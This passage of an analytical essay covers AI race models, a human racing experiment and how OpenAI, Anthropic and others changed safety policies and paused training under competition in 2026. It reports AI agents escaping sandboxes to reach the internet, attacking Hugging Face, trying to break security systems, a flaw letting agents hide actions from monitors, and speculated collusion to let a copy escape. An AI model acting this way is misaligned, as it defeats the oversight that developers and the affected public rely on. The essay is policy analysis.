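| 5 teams, e = 1, µ = 10 | 0% | 0.5% | 22% |

The value of µ matters most. At µ = 1, dropping every precaution helps a team as much as going from the lowest possible capability to the highest. At µ = 10, it helps only a tenth as much as that gain in capability, so teams have little reason to cut corners. Nobody knows which value is closer to the truth for AI. If a month of safety testing barely delays a project that takes two years, µ is high and racing does little harm.

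Adding teams usually makes the race more dangerous, but not always. At µ = 10, if each team knows only its own capability, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 1.3% to 0.5%. Only weak teams cut corners in that case, and a weak team is less likely to beat four rivals than one. If all the teams know one another's capabilities, five teams are more dangerous than two, because a rival is usually close behind the leader. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, 2026) has a clearer result in its model, where splitting a fixed amount of resources among more developers shifts more of them towards speed.

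Armstrong and colleagues (2013) also find that ignorance is the safest condition, but it would be unwise to base a policy of secrecy on this result. The teams in their model choose a safety level once and never revise it. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that keep choosing how fast to advance, and find that hidden capabilities make it harder for them to hold back. This is probably because a firm that is willing to slow down if its rival does needs to see whether the rival has.

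Uncertainty about a costly mistake normally makes investors wait. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) explains why this may not hold for AGI. If launching a system carries a 10% risk of catastrophe, and your rival will launch an equally risky one if you don't, you face the same 10% risk either way. The risk therefore doesn't affect your decision, and only the prize does. This argument depends on the rival being certain to launch. If your restraint gave the rival even a moderate chance of waiting too, the risk of catastrophe would again be a reason to wait.

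### When a rule helps and when it does harm

In *To regulate or not*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) ask when it would be worth forcing developers to be careful. In their main example, a reckless developer works 1.5 times as fast as a careful one but has a probability p of suffering a setback and losing everything. Developers in the model tend to copy whoever is earning more.

Suppose the race will end soon and the final prize is much larger than anything developers earn along the way. Two careful developers get half the prize each. Two reckless developers also get half each and finish 1.5 times as fast, but each has a probability p of losing its share. The model measures earnings per unit of time, so both developers earn more if both are reckless than if both are careful when 1.5 × (1 − p) is more than 1, which means p is below one third.

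Whether developers become careful depends on a different comparison, between what each strategy earns in total against one careful rival and one reckless rival. A careful developer gets half the prize against the careful rival and nothing against the reckless one, a total of 0.5. A reckless developer gets the whole prize against the careful rival and half against the reckless one, a total of 1.5, which we again multiply by 1.5 × (1 − p). Carefulness spreads only if the product is less than 0.5, which requires p to be above 78%.

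Regulation therefore helps when the risk is between 33% and 78%, where developers would all be better off being careful but end up reckless. Above 78% they are careful without a rule, and below 33% a rule would only slow them down. With more than two developers, no level of risk makes them careful without a rule, and regulation is needed over a wider range.

If the final prize is far off, developers care more about what they earn from today's products. Careful developers then usually do better, especially if people often catch unsafe ones and refuse to use their products. Han and colleagues treat detection as a simple form of regulation, but customers who abandoned an unsafe product would have the same effect. When the risk is low, developers in a long race can be too careful, and everyone would gain if they took more chances. Of the results from these models, this is the closest to the accelerationist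 view. In a later article for general readers, Han, Pereira and Lenaerts (2022) warn against applying one rule to every AI race and say that the races due to end soonest need regulation most.

The 33% figure looks absurdly high for a technology that might kill people because the model counts only what developers earn. The paper also covers setbacks that hit all the racers together, but not harm to anyone outside the race. Suppose outsiders lose 99 times as much as the developer does from each setback. Recklessness is then worthwhile for society only if p is below a hundredth of 33%, or about 0.3%. Developers would still race at any risk up to 78%, because their own gains and losses don't change. Regulation that worked would help over nearly all of that range.

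The version published in 2020, *To Regulate or Not*, points out that people may also start a race by mistake, because they believe one is already under way and act on that belief. A company that wrongly thinks a rival is a month behind will take the same safety shortcuts as one that is right.

### Paying people to race

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested a game like this with people in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. They recruited 471 participants online, of whom 340 finished. Each played a technology company against one other person and chose between "Safe" and "Unsafe" development in every round. Safe moved a player forward one step, and Unsafe moved them one and a half. The game lasted at least five rounds, then had a 20% chance of ending after each round.

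Choosing Unsafe also earned players more immediately. Each player got 1 unit if both chose Safe and 2 if both chose Unsafe. If they chose differently, the unsafe player got 2.4 and the safe one 0.6. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize. But a winner who had always chosen Unsafe risked losing everything earned in the game. The researchers set this risk at 10%, 60% or 90% for different participants, and halved it for those who had chosen Unsafe half the time.

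When the maximum risk was 90%, the highest level, two players who always chose Safe could expect about £1.18 each, and two who always chose Unsafe could expect 14p each. Yet from the second round on, participants chose Unsafe about 56% of the time, almost the same as when the maximum risk was 60%. Before collecting the data, the researchers had predicted a difference between the two risk levels. They had also predicted that people's willingness to gamble, measured in a separate task, would affect how often they chose Unsafe, but they found no sign of this.

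At a maximum risk of 10%, 64% of choices were unsafe. The gap is about a third of a standard deviation, which is fairly small, and it may also reflect who took part. The researchers added the 10% group later, and 69% of its members were South African, compared with 23% of the 60% group. Once the researchers controlled for nationality and other characteristics, the gap was no longer statistically significant.

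The rival's previous choice mattered more. In one of the simpler analyses, the odds of choosing Unsafe were 2.4 times as high if the rival had chosen it in the round before, so someone who would otherwise choose it half the time would do so about 70% of the time. But the researchers did not plan this analysis in advance. In another model, which allows some pairs to be more reckless than others throughout, the effect is less than half as large and just misses statistical significance.

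The evidence for the claim in the paper's title, that falling behind makes people reckless, is weaker still. If both players had just chosen Safe, each step a player was ahead reduced their odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter. This result is barely significant, and it stops being significant if the analysis leaves out what people did in the first round. After players had themselves chosen Unsafe, those who were ahead were, if anything, slightly more reckless. I would not be surprised if the claim is true, but this experiment is only weak evidence for it.

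### What a £2 prize can tell us about companies

Every participant had a rival, so the experiment can't show whether people would have been more careful alone. Older contest experiments address that question more directly. In several cited by Fernández Domingos and Han, people often took bigger risks when a gamble could improve their rank, when they were unlikely to win otherwise, or when the winner took nearly everything.

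The rules also differed from an AI catastrophe in that only a winner could suffer a setback, while extinction would kill the losers too. In the game, a player who faced a reckless rival could be perfectly safe by staying half a step behind, which was the best response when the maximum risk was 90%.

A person clicking a button for £2 has no board, lawyers or reputation, and loses very little if the gamble fails. A company has all three and might be much more careful, or it might be less careful because its managers are gambling partly with other people's money and lives. We therefore can't use the experiment to estimate how often companies cut corners. It is more believable as evidence that people may match a rival's recklessness without having any taste for risk, because players in many other repeated games also copy their opponents. If companies do the same, one careless developer could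 make the others careless, and replacing a reckless chief executive with a cautious one might help less than we would hope.

### When competition makes a company safer

Accelerationists can accept all this arithmetic and reply that the models leave out the customer. Armstrong's teams sell nothing until the race is over, so nobody can reward them for being careful. We can add customers by asking whether one more safety measure would pay for itself. A company that cares only about money should adopt it if

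D + aL > k + dG

where D is the extra profit from buyers who notice the improvement, a is the reduction in the chance of an accident, L is what the company itself would lose in an accident, k is the cost of the measure, d is the reduction in the company's chance of coming first, and G is how much more first place is worth than second.

Suppose a month of extra testing costs a company $50 million and lowers the chance of an accident by one percentage point. An accident would cost the company $20 billion, so the testing saves it $200 million on average. It also brings in $100 million from buyers who notice the extra testing. But the delay lowers the company's chance of coming first by two percentage points, and first place is worth an extra $30 billion, so the delay costs $600 million on average. The company skips the testing because it would cost $650 million in total and bring in or save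 only $300 million. The table changes one assumption at a time, with amounts in millions of dollars.

| Situation | Gain from buyers (D) | Accident losses avoided (aL) | Cost of testing (k) | Cost of delay (dG) | Does the company test? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 100 | 200 | 50 | 600 | No |
| Buyers can check the result | 500 | 200 | 50 | 600 | Yes |
| An accident would cost the company $60 billion | 100 | 600 | 50 | 600 | Yes |
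| The company is far ahead | 100 | 200 | 50 | 60 | Yes |
| The company has no rivals | 0 | 200 | 50 | 0 | Yes |

The last row shows that a company can be safe without competition. Competition improves safety only if rivals add more to D, by giving customers an alternative, than to dG, by threatening to overtake. Rivals may also reduce L, because a company with thin profits has less to lose. But competition can still lead a company to do testing that it wouldn't do without rivals. If the testing cost $250 million, the company without rivals wouldn't do it. A company that was far ahead of its rivals and had buyers who could check the result still would, because it would gain $700 million and lose only $310 million.

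### What each side has to assume

Accelerationists assume that D is large. They picture AI development working like much of the software industry, with a long series of products in which customers notice faults and switch, and no single release decides everything. Coming first is then worth little, because developers will soon have another chance.

People who fear a race assume that G is enormous and that several developers are close together. Rendall and colleagues, who focus mainly on the United States and China, warn that believing superintelligence could bring global dominance may start a race to the bottom on safety practices and rules. A government in such a race has even less reason than a company to be careful, since it has no customers who could leave.

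Verdon's argument against slowing down makes his market argument harder to defend. If people must "accelerate or die", as he told Manifold, then falling behind is ruinous, dG is very large, and a company should skip the extra month of testing. If he means instead that societies die when they give up on progress, and that a company can survive a month's delay, then a rule imposing that delay on all companies would do much less harm than he suggests.

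The safety side's argument also has a difficulty, because if developers believed a careless launch would probably kill them, L would include their own lives and they would have a strong reason to stop. Fudenberg and Koh find that high risk rules out racing and that low risk lets it continue indefinitely. A deadly race is therefore most likely if the danger is moderate, or if it is high but company leaders think it is low.

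## What AI companies have done under competition

OpenAI and Anthropic have put some of their concerns about rivals in writing. Both publish rules for handling dangerous models, and those rules now depend partly on what competitors do. In 2026, both companies also stopped some of their work for safety reasons, so we can ask who or what made them stop.

### OpenAI's clause about careless rivals

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sorts dangerous models into two levels. A "High" model makes an existing danger much worse, for example by helping a novice make a known biological weapon. A "Critical" model creates a new danger, for example by breaking into many well-defended computer systems without human help. OpenAI promises to have adequate safeguards before it releases a model at either level, and also while it develops a Critical one.

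The framework also lets OpenAI relax its safeguards if another company releases such a model without comparable ones. In doing so, OpenAI must not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, must publicly admit what it is doing, and must stay more protective than the rival. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of this clause the day after the framework came out.

The clause makes some sense when the risk is misuse. If terrorists can get instructions for making a virus from a rival's model, OpenAI saves few lives by refusing to provide them, and its refusals still annoy biologists who ask harmless questions.

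It makes much less sense for loss of control. If a rival's AI has a 1% chance of escaping and OpenAI's has an independent 1% chance, the chance that at least one escapes is almost 2%. OpenAI's safeguards therefore reduce the overall risk by nearly as much as they would if the rival did not exist. Yet the clause also applies to AI that improves itself, where, according to the framework, human control is at stake. The condition about overall risk ought to stop OpenAI from relaxing its safeguards in that case, but OpenAI's own leaders decide whether that condition is met, overseen by a board committee.

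If every developer adopted the same clause, each could lower its safeguards to just above those of the least careful company. OpenAI clearly expected this kind of pressure, but its posts from August and September 2026 describe stricter safeguards and do not invoke the clause.

### Anthropic withdraws a promise

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, went further than OpenAI's framework. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pause development if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. The commitment made no exception based on what competitors did.

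Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment because of what it calls a "collective action problem": if careful companies stop while others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful ones can no longer do useful safety research.

Under its new policy, Anthropic promises to delay in two situations. If it is clearly ahead, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If all its serious competitors can make such an argument, it will wait until its own protections are at least as good as theirs. It does not promise to wait when it is level with a careless rival, which is when race models predict the most danger.

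Anthropic has since softened this a little. In April 2026 it added that it might pause in other cases too, and the July version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* says it would "strongly consider" doing so, which does not commit it to pausing.

Anthropic had other reasons for the change besides competition. Semafor reported that one executive said it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", but Anthropic acknowledges in the policy that the situation it describes had not yet arisen. In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) also says that its tests could no longer settle whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it couldn't argue that the risk was low, but passing them didn't show that the risk was high either. Some of the protections it had promised might also be impossible for one company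 to build. Anthropic cites a report by the think tank RAND that says stopping the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible".

A company without rivals would have had the same two problems. The old policy was to stop if they arose, but a company loses much more by stopping when it has rivals.

The Anthropic employee who led the rewrite defended it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. The employee said Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones, but accepted that Anthropic had given people the impression that it was binding itself. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the post replied that Anthropic employees had never described the commitment as conditional on what others did, and called the change "massive". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz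 was disappointed but appreciated the honesty, arguing in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that breaking a promise officially is better than changing it quietly just before a release.

A promise to pause restrains a company only when pausing is expensive, and Anthropic withdrew its promise before pausing became expensive. The withdrawal is good evidence that competition weakens commitments, but it doesn't show how much danger the change added.

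### Precautions that did spread

The first version of the policy also had some success. Anthropic hoped it would start a "race to the top", in which companies compete to have better safeguards. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months of the policy's announcement. To meet its own rules, Anthropic built filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons, and it put the full set of protections into use in May 2025. Some other companies have built similar filters.

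Amodei says that when recruits join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he tells them to say so to the companies they turned down. Those companies then become much more interested in the practice, he writes, "almost without fail". Mowshowitz, who quotes him in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, mostly likes this but worries that candidates may exaggerate how much they care about the practice to fit in at Anthropic.

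Companies compete for researchers as well as customers, so this is a kind of market discipline. So far it has mainly spread precautions that companies can afford. Anthropic says it could adopt its May 2025 protections at reasonable cost even if other companies did not, but doubts that this will be true of the stricter ones.

Under the new policy, Anthropic publishes safety goals, which it does not treat as firm commitments, and grades its own progress. It planned to develop a better internal method for finding ways around its biological weapons filters by January 2027. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it finished in October 2026, almost three months early. Public goals can evidently motivate a company, but Anthropic chose this goal and judged whether it had met it.

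### What the companies stopped doing

The Hugging Face attack in July and the new abilities of OpenAI's Astra model led to the first big pauses in training. OpenAI stopped some of its reinforcement learning, a stage in which a model tries tasks and gets rewards for success. Anthropic later delayed its next round of pre-training, the earlier stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text.

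| What the company held back | For how long | The reason it gave |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: reinforcement learning on its latest models meant for release | Two weeks, summer 2026 | To improve security and monitoring |
| OpenAI: its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August | To gather more evidence of alignment first |
| OpenAI: reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models | 11 days, until 1 October | An agent had reached the internet |
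| Anthropic: pre-training of its next model | At least six weeks, until January 2027 | To improve safeguards |
| Anthropic: using a new frontier model to improve future ones | 14 days for each model | To slow AI's improvement of itself |

OpenAI also gave up its planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, Reuters reported in September. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) confirmed that the company had held the model back and said its new safety requirements were slowing releases.

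OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that these measures brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors, so a company that spent $1 billion running closely monitored models would pay about $200 million more to monitor them. If the monitoring indicates that a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to show that it is a false alarm. Otherwise, they are expected to stop the activity.

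But OpenAI kept working on products for customers during the August pause, Fortune (2026) reported. Under its framework, OpenAI is to "halt further development" of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards. After OpenAI decided on 7 August that Astra might be Critical, it let some Astra training continue under stricter controls and kept many other Astra workloads paused. This followed the framework only if OpenAI had already specified adequate safeguards, and OpenAI itself judged whether it had.

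On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that Astra was Critical and that its safeguards were strong enough for release. In one of OpenAI's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to break into the surrounding security systems instead of solving its task 56% of the time, while Astra never did. But in a simulation by the UK AI Security Institute, Astra completed far more unauthorised attacks than GPT-5.6 Sol. The tests used different scenarios and perhaps different versions of Astra, so both results may be right. Still, a customer who had read only OpenAI's post would have been too confident that Astra would stay within its limits.

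Outsiders have checked only some of the repairs. In October METR and Redwood Research reported several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it had fixed all those affecting its production safeguards, but that the two groups had not verified the fixes. By then OpenAI had used teams of its own agents to attack its defences. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* reports that the agents escaped their restricted environments and reached the live internet. OpenAI repaired the flaws they found before it resumed training.

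Anthropic acted later. It halted some evaluations and paused some training environments during the summer, but in mid-August it said its most capable models would not need a pause if it followed the safeguards in its latest report (Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026)). By the end of November it had paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety work could keep up, according to Eadicicco's *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026).

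### Did customers or investors make them stop?

Customers can choose whether to buy a product, but not whether a company does a training run. The Hugging Face attack happened during an internal test, which customers didn't know about and couldn't have stopped. They could have punished OpenAI only afterwards, by deciding they no longer trusted it. OpenAI didn't mention losing any customers in its August and September posts, though it would have had little reason to disclose such losses.

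OpenAI advertises Astra as its "most aligned model to date", so it evidently thinks some buyers care about safety. It also warned buyers that the safeguards would sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, including tasks unrelated to cybersecurity. A bank that gives an agent access to its accounts may accept those interruptions, but someone who wants a long programming job finished overnight may prefer a rival without them.

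The people at risk may not be customers. By late October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity linked to its agents. Some of them may buy from OpenAI, but those that don't can't respond by cancelling a subscription.

We have slightly more direct evidence about investors. Anthropic sold shares to the public in November at $83 each. On 30 November, when Amodei announced the delay to the next model and the 14-day waiting period, the shares were up about 8% in early trading, at $98.85 (The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*). This counts against the idea that shareholders always force AI companies to race.

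The rise doesn't show that investors wanted the delay. The shares had been below $83 the week before and must have been about $91.50 before the rise, so they were already moving by similar amounts for other reasons. Investors may also have expected a longer delay, or decided that six weeks hardly mattered.

### Staff, law and conviction

Employees know far more than customers about a company's models, and researchers who resign are hard to replace. Until July 2026, Anthropic gave its complete risk reports to all staff with ordinary clearance. It now gives them to at least 200 employees, and versions with minimal redactions to many more. Anthropic said some of the information was too sensitive to share so widely as the company grew. This is a sensible precaution against leaks, but it leaves fewer employees able to object to a decision.

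No law seems to have required the August pause. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) quotes a White House official as saying that OpenAI had "voluntarily informed" the administration of its plans. California and the European Union already regulated the largest models, and OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how the company meets their requirements. But California's maximum penalty of $1 million is far less than the cost of delaying a frontier model.

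Fear of future laws is a more plausible motive. An article on the website of Rep. Lieu's office described OpenAI's new controls alongside a proposed AI Kill Switch Act. A company that expected Congress to act might tighten its own controls first, either to make a law seem unnecessary or to influence what the law required. It would be responding to possible legislation as well as to the market, so an accelerationist couldn't credit its restraint to competition alone.

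The companies say they acted from conviction. Altman wrote in August that OpenAI had always said it would act if capabilities were outstripping safety. OpenAI's pauses followed a serious incident or an alarming test result, so they are good evidence that it responds to visible warnings. Amodei says that neither an incident nor a credible suspicion of one prompted Anthropic's November delay. If so, the delay is better evidence of conviction, because Anthropic gave up time before anything forced it to.

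These explanations can all be partly true. A chief executive who is afraid of AI may also want to keep worried researchers from leaving, impress banks and avoid a hearing in Congress. We can't tell from the public record how much each motive mattered.

### Fourteen days instead of sixty

In his November essay, Amodei recommended that developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve future ones. Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait. He says Anthropic may lengthen it, and that even a short wait stops a new model from starting work on its successor immediately.

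A company that finished two models a year and waited 60 days after each could fall up to four months behind a rival that didn't wait, compared with up to four weeks if it waited 14 days. Amodei recommends a wait at least four times as long as the one his company has adopted alone. Competition is an obvious explanation for the difference, though we don't know that he chose the shorter period for this reason.

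AI companies have asked for help in slowing down. The "Pacing the Frontier" letter of July 2026 called for coordination, and so did Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* in September. According to Semafor, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had suggested earlier in the year that no company could slow down alone without regulators getting involved. OpenAI and Anthropic have since each slowed down alone for a few weeks, though neither has tried it for as long as a year.

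In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says he thinks the risk from AI depends on how developers train, inspect and test their models, and on whether they are "willing (or required)" to hold a model back. He rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster, and he proposes principles for legislation. Anthropic plans to publish a policy framework on the pace of development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

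Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic is still racing. It wants to be among the leaders so that others will copy its safety practices, but this encourages them to race towards superintelligence too. If those practices are far from good enough, as he believes, this is a bad bargain. He also points out that a company could set the same example from second place.

### A slowdown that suits the leaders

When an industry's leading companies propose that everybody slow down together, an accelerationist will suspect a cartel. Suppose three leading AI developers each spend $5 billion a month to keep up with the other two. If all three stop for three months, each saves $15 billion and none falls behind the others. They would like this arrangement even if AI were perfectly safe, so their support for it is weak evidence that AI is dangerous.

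A pause that binds only the three leaders would give every other company three months to catch up, so the leaders gain only if the companies behind them stop too. If self-interest explains the proposals, we should expect the leaders to want rules that also hold back start-ups and developers of open models. Anthropic instead says in its policy that regulators should try to spare smaller developers unnecessary work. That is some evidence against the cartel explanation, but start-ups would still face the full cost of compliance if they grew large enough to compete at the frontier.

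A cartel also can't explain why a company would pause alone. In August OpenAI paused for two weeks, giving its rivals time to gain on it, while Anthropic was saying that its own models needed no pause. OpenAI may have expected the pause to help its reputation, since both companies were preparing to sell shares, but no other company had promised to join it.

Accelerationists could use these solitary pauses to argue that nobody needs an agreement. ETV Bharat reported that Meta delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, mentioned the delay in September while implying that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary. After the Hugging Face attack, Nvidia led the creation of an Open Secure AI Alliance. Its more than 100 members, including Microsoft and SpaceX, plan to develop shared security standards for AI agents (Profile.ru's *OpenAI на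 2 недели приостановила обучение мощных моделей по соображениям безопасности*). Companies can organise this kind of defence much faster than a legislature can pass a law.

Security standards are a comparatively easy case, because a company that keeps its agents under control also protects its own systems and reputation. It is harder for a company to keep waiting when the danger is uncertain and a rival is about to overtake it. Anthropic has said it will extend its delay beyond January if it is not satisfied with its progress on safety. If a competitor has released a much better model by then, we will learn more about Anthropic's willingness to wait from its decision than we could from a six-week delay.

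## Whether many competing AIs would keep a dangerous one in check

Anthropic's willingness to wait would matter less if the world could survive a careless developer. Accelerationists think it could, as long as enough people have capable AI. They think that if thousands of companies, governments and hobbyists ran strong systems, an AI that turned on people would face many others of similar ability, whose owners would want to stop it, and no company or state could use AI to rule everyone else. The main way to spread AI this widely is to release models with *open weights*, trained parameters that anyone can download and run.

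### Why Verdon fears a gap

Verdon told Manifold that the greatest danger is a huge gap in AI power, because a company or country far ahead of the others could predict their behaviour well enough to control them. He also fears that governments will merge with their leading labs, leaving each great power with a single, extremely capable AI. He expects those AIs to fight large wars, and thinks nobody would have a reason to fight on that scale if AI were decentralised. That seems too hopeful, since the European powers of 1914 had many competing companies and still went to war.

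Verdon's point about capture is stronger. Whoever captures the centre of a centralised system controls all of it, while in a decentralised one the other parts can outgrow the captured part. He considers Amodei a good person but thinks somebody worse could take Anthropic from him. On the Lex Fridman Podcast, Verdon called for a "separation of AI and state" and a "near equilibrium of capabilities", with open models close behind the leaders. The headline of Reason's *Guillaume Verdon* (2024) compares this to the right to bear arms, calling it a "Second Amendment for AI".

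Verdon's example is Anthropic's dispute with the US government over Fable and Mythos, which caused some customers to lose access. He thinks the dispute would have mattered much less if OpenAI and xAI had had equally capable models. Nobody can withdraw weights that people have already downloaded.

Many safety advocates share his fear of concentrated power. Dictators have always needed soldiers and officials, who sometimes refuse orders, but a ruler with enough obedient AI would not need them. These advocates disagree with him about whether spreading AI widely would create a worse danger.

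### When a balance lasts

On the 80,000 Hours podcast, Buterin said that if every AI improves exponentially, the ratios of power between them stay the same. But if the growth rate itself rises, the leader pulls away. In his worst case, somebody makes a sudden leap, uses it to find the next improvements before anyone else, and takes over.

Suppose the followers are always six months behind the leader. If AI's power doubles every six months, the leader is twice as powerful as they are. If the doubling time falls to one month, the same six-month lead makes it 64 times as powerful.

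Verdon said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that he doubts a sudden takeoff will happen and expects "one big exponential". His balance of power among competing AIs depends on that forecast. Companies already use their models to help build the next ones, which could speed up growth.

### Patching a browser and stopping a virus

A balance of power also requires defenders to keep up with attackers. The best evidence that they can comes from software. Anthropic reports that its Opus 4.6 model found 22 security flaws in the Firefox browser in February 2026, more than all sources combined had reported in any month of 2025. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, then sent fixes to hundreds of millions of users. After getting access to the more capable Claude Mythos Preview, Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in April, compared with about 420 in the previous 14 months, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20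 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* declares that defenders "finally have a chance to win, decisively".

But a fix can also show attackers where the flaw was. Anthropic tested Mythos Preview on 18 recent Firefox patches, and it built 8 working attacks without human help. In October, the non-profit Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, could do the same before users received the update. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the cost at roughly $1,000 per attack. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) explains that the company normally keeps detailed bug reports private for several months to protect people who update slowly, but this protects them less if an AI can work out the flaw from the fix.

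Hugging Face used an open model, GLM-5.2, to help defend itself against OpenAI's agents in July, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Henry Papadatos of the non-profit SaferAI calls this overstated, because a criminal gang can change tactics in a week and a hospital can't. Both may be right, but about different victims. A browser maker can update its users' software automatically, while a hospital may depend on old machines that are hard to replace.

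Engineered disease is much harder to defend against. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the best models beat its expert baseline on open-ended chemistry and biology questions by up to 60%, and can increasingly help people in the laboratory. Answering questions well is still far from making a weapon. But in *Pick Your Poison*, an August 2026 interview on The Cognitive Revolution, Mowshowitz pointed out that biology may give less warning than hacking. Hackers with better tools break into the weakest targets first, so everyone else can see the danger growing, whereas a pathogen either can sustain a pandemic or can't.

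Suppose 20 groups attempt an attack, and defenders have a 95% chance of stopping each one. On average, one gets through. If the groups are hackers, one organisation is disrupted for a while and the others learn from it. But if they are all trying to start a pandemic, there is a 64% chance that at least one succeeds. To reduce that chance to 5%, defenders would have to stop about 99.75% of attempts. Good AIs might help them do so, but spreading capable AI would also increase the number of groups able to attempt an attack. The air filters in Buterin's d/acc proposal would help too, but they take years to install.

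### Would the other AIs help?

Suppose five companies each build an AI that has a 10% chance of secretly being hostile. If the chances are independent, all five will be hostile only once in 100,000 times, so there will almost always be a good AI to raise the alarm. But if half of each AI's risk comes from a flaw in a training method that all the companies use, the chance that all five are hostile together is about 5%, which is 5,000 times as high.

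AI companies use similar methods, and some train their models on the answers of a rival's model, a practice called *distillation*. The Decoder suggests that distillation may help explain why Kimi K3, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, trails American models at hacking. A model trained this way might also pick up the rival model's faults. In a 2025 experiment, Alex Cloud and colleagues made a model favor owls and had it generate lists of numbers. A second model trained on those numbers came to favor owls too, but the effect largely disappeared when the two models were built on different base models. Rivals that build their own base models may therefore be less likely to inherit hidden faults this way, though they could still copy faults that are visible in the answers.

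AIs might also cooperate with the one they are supposed to stop. OpenAI's agents worked together in the Hugging Face attack, although they all came from one developer, so this is weaker evidence of how rivals' models would behave. Mowshowitz thinks more advanced Claude models increasingly reason as if similar minds will make the same choice. If so, a model guarding a copy of itself might let the copy escape because it expects the copy would do the same for it, even if the two never communicate. Using another company's model as the guard would make this less likely.

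An accelerationist can reply that AIs with different goals have good reasons to compete, and that their owners can reward them for exposing one another. This is plausible, but AIs that keep one another in check won't necessarily protect people. Russia, Prussia and Austria were rivals in the late eighteenth century, and they preserved the balance of power among themselves partly by dividing up Poland, until they had taken all of it by 1795.

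### Obedient AIs could still crowd people out

Kulveit and colleagues fear that people could gradually lose their influence as AI takes over their work, even if every AI obeys its owner. Mowshowitz made a similar argument when his interviewer, Nathan Labenz, told him that the AI safety researcher David Dalrymple, known as Davidad, had lowered his p(doom) from around 70% to under 5%. Dalrymple thinks that training models on written principles makes them good, and that customers' reactions will push developers towards that method.

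Mowshowitz doubts that customers will reject untrustworthy AIs. He said OpenAI's o3 model was notorious for lying, but people used it anyway because it was the smartest available. He also argued that a 95% chance of alignment means a p(doom) of at least 5%, because even if superintelligences are obedient, their competition for resources could still leave people with nothing.

If the chance of that were 20%, the total would be 5% + 0.95 × 20%, or 24%. The 5% may be too high, because it assumes that a misaligned AI always causes a catastrophe, when other AIs might stop it. But other AIs would not reduce the remaining 19 points, which come from AIs doing what their owners want. Fiercer competition might increase that part of the risk.

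### Few leaders and many followers

The AI market is much less evenly balanced than Verdon would like. In Epoch AI's May 2026 index, which combines many tests, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta all had models above 155, while Kimi K2.6, one of the strongest open-weight models, scored about 152. Nearly everyone also depends on the same few suppliers. Verdon worries that somebody could control AI by capturing Nvidia, which designs most of the chips, TSMC, which makes them in Taiwan, or ASML, which builds the machines TSMC needs. His own company is developing a different kind of chip, so he would profit from a shift away from these suppliers.

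Very few companies can afford to train a leading AI model, and fewer still can do it repeatedly. Epoch AI roughly estimates that xAI used 5 × 10²⁶ calculations to train Grok 4, released in July 2025. If a chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second and costs $2 an hour to rent, the computing would cost about $700 million, not counting salaries or failed experiments.

Matching a leading model costs much less than building the first one. Six months after Grok 4 came out, Moonshot released Kimi K2.5, which scored about the same on Epoch's index. By the same calculation, its training would have cost about $8 million. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) says that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks that brought Anthropic annual revenue of more than $65 billion. This is good evidence for Verdon's view that open models can stop a leader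 from dominating the market.

But having the same model does not give people the same power. A company with a million chips can run far more copies than a hospital with ten, and can use them to look for the next improvement.

Estimates of how far open models trail the best closed ones differ by subject and method:

| Who measured it | What they measured | Lag of open models |
|---|---|---|
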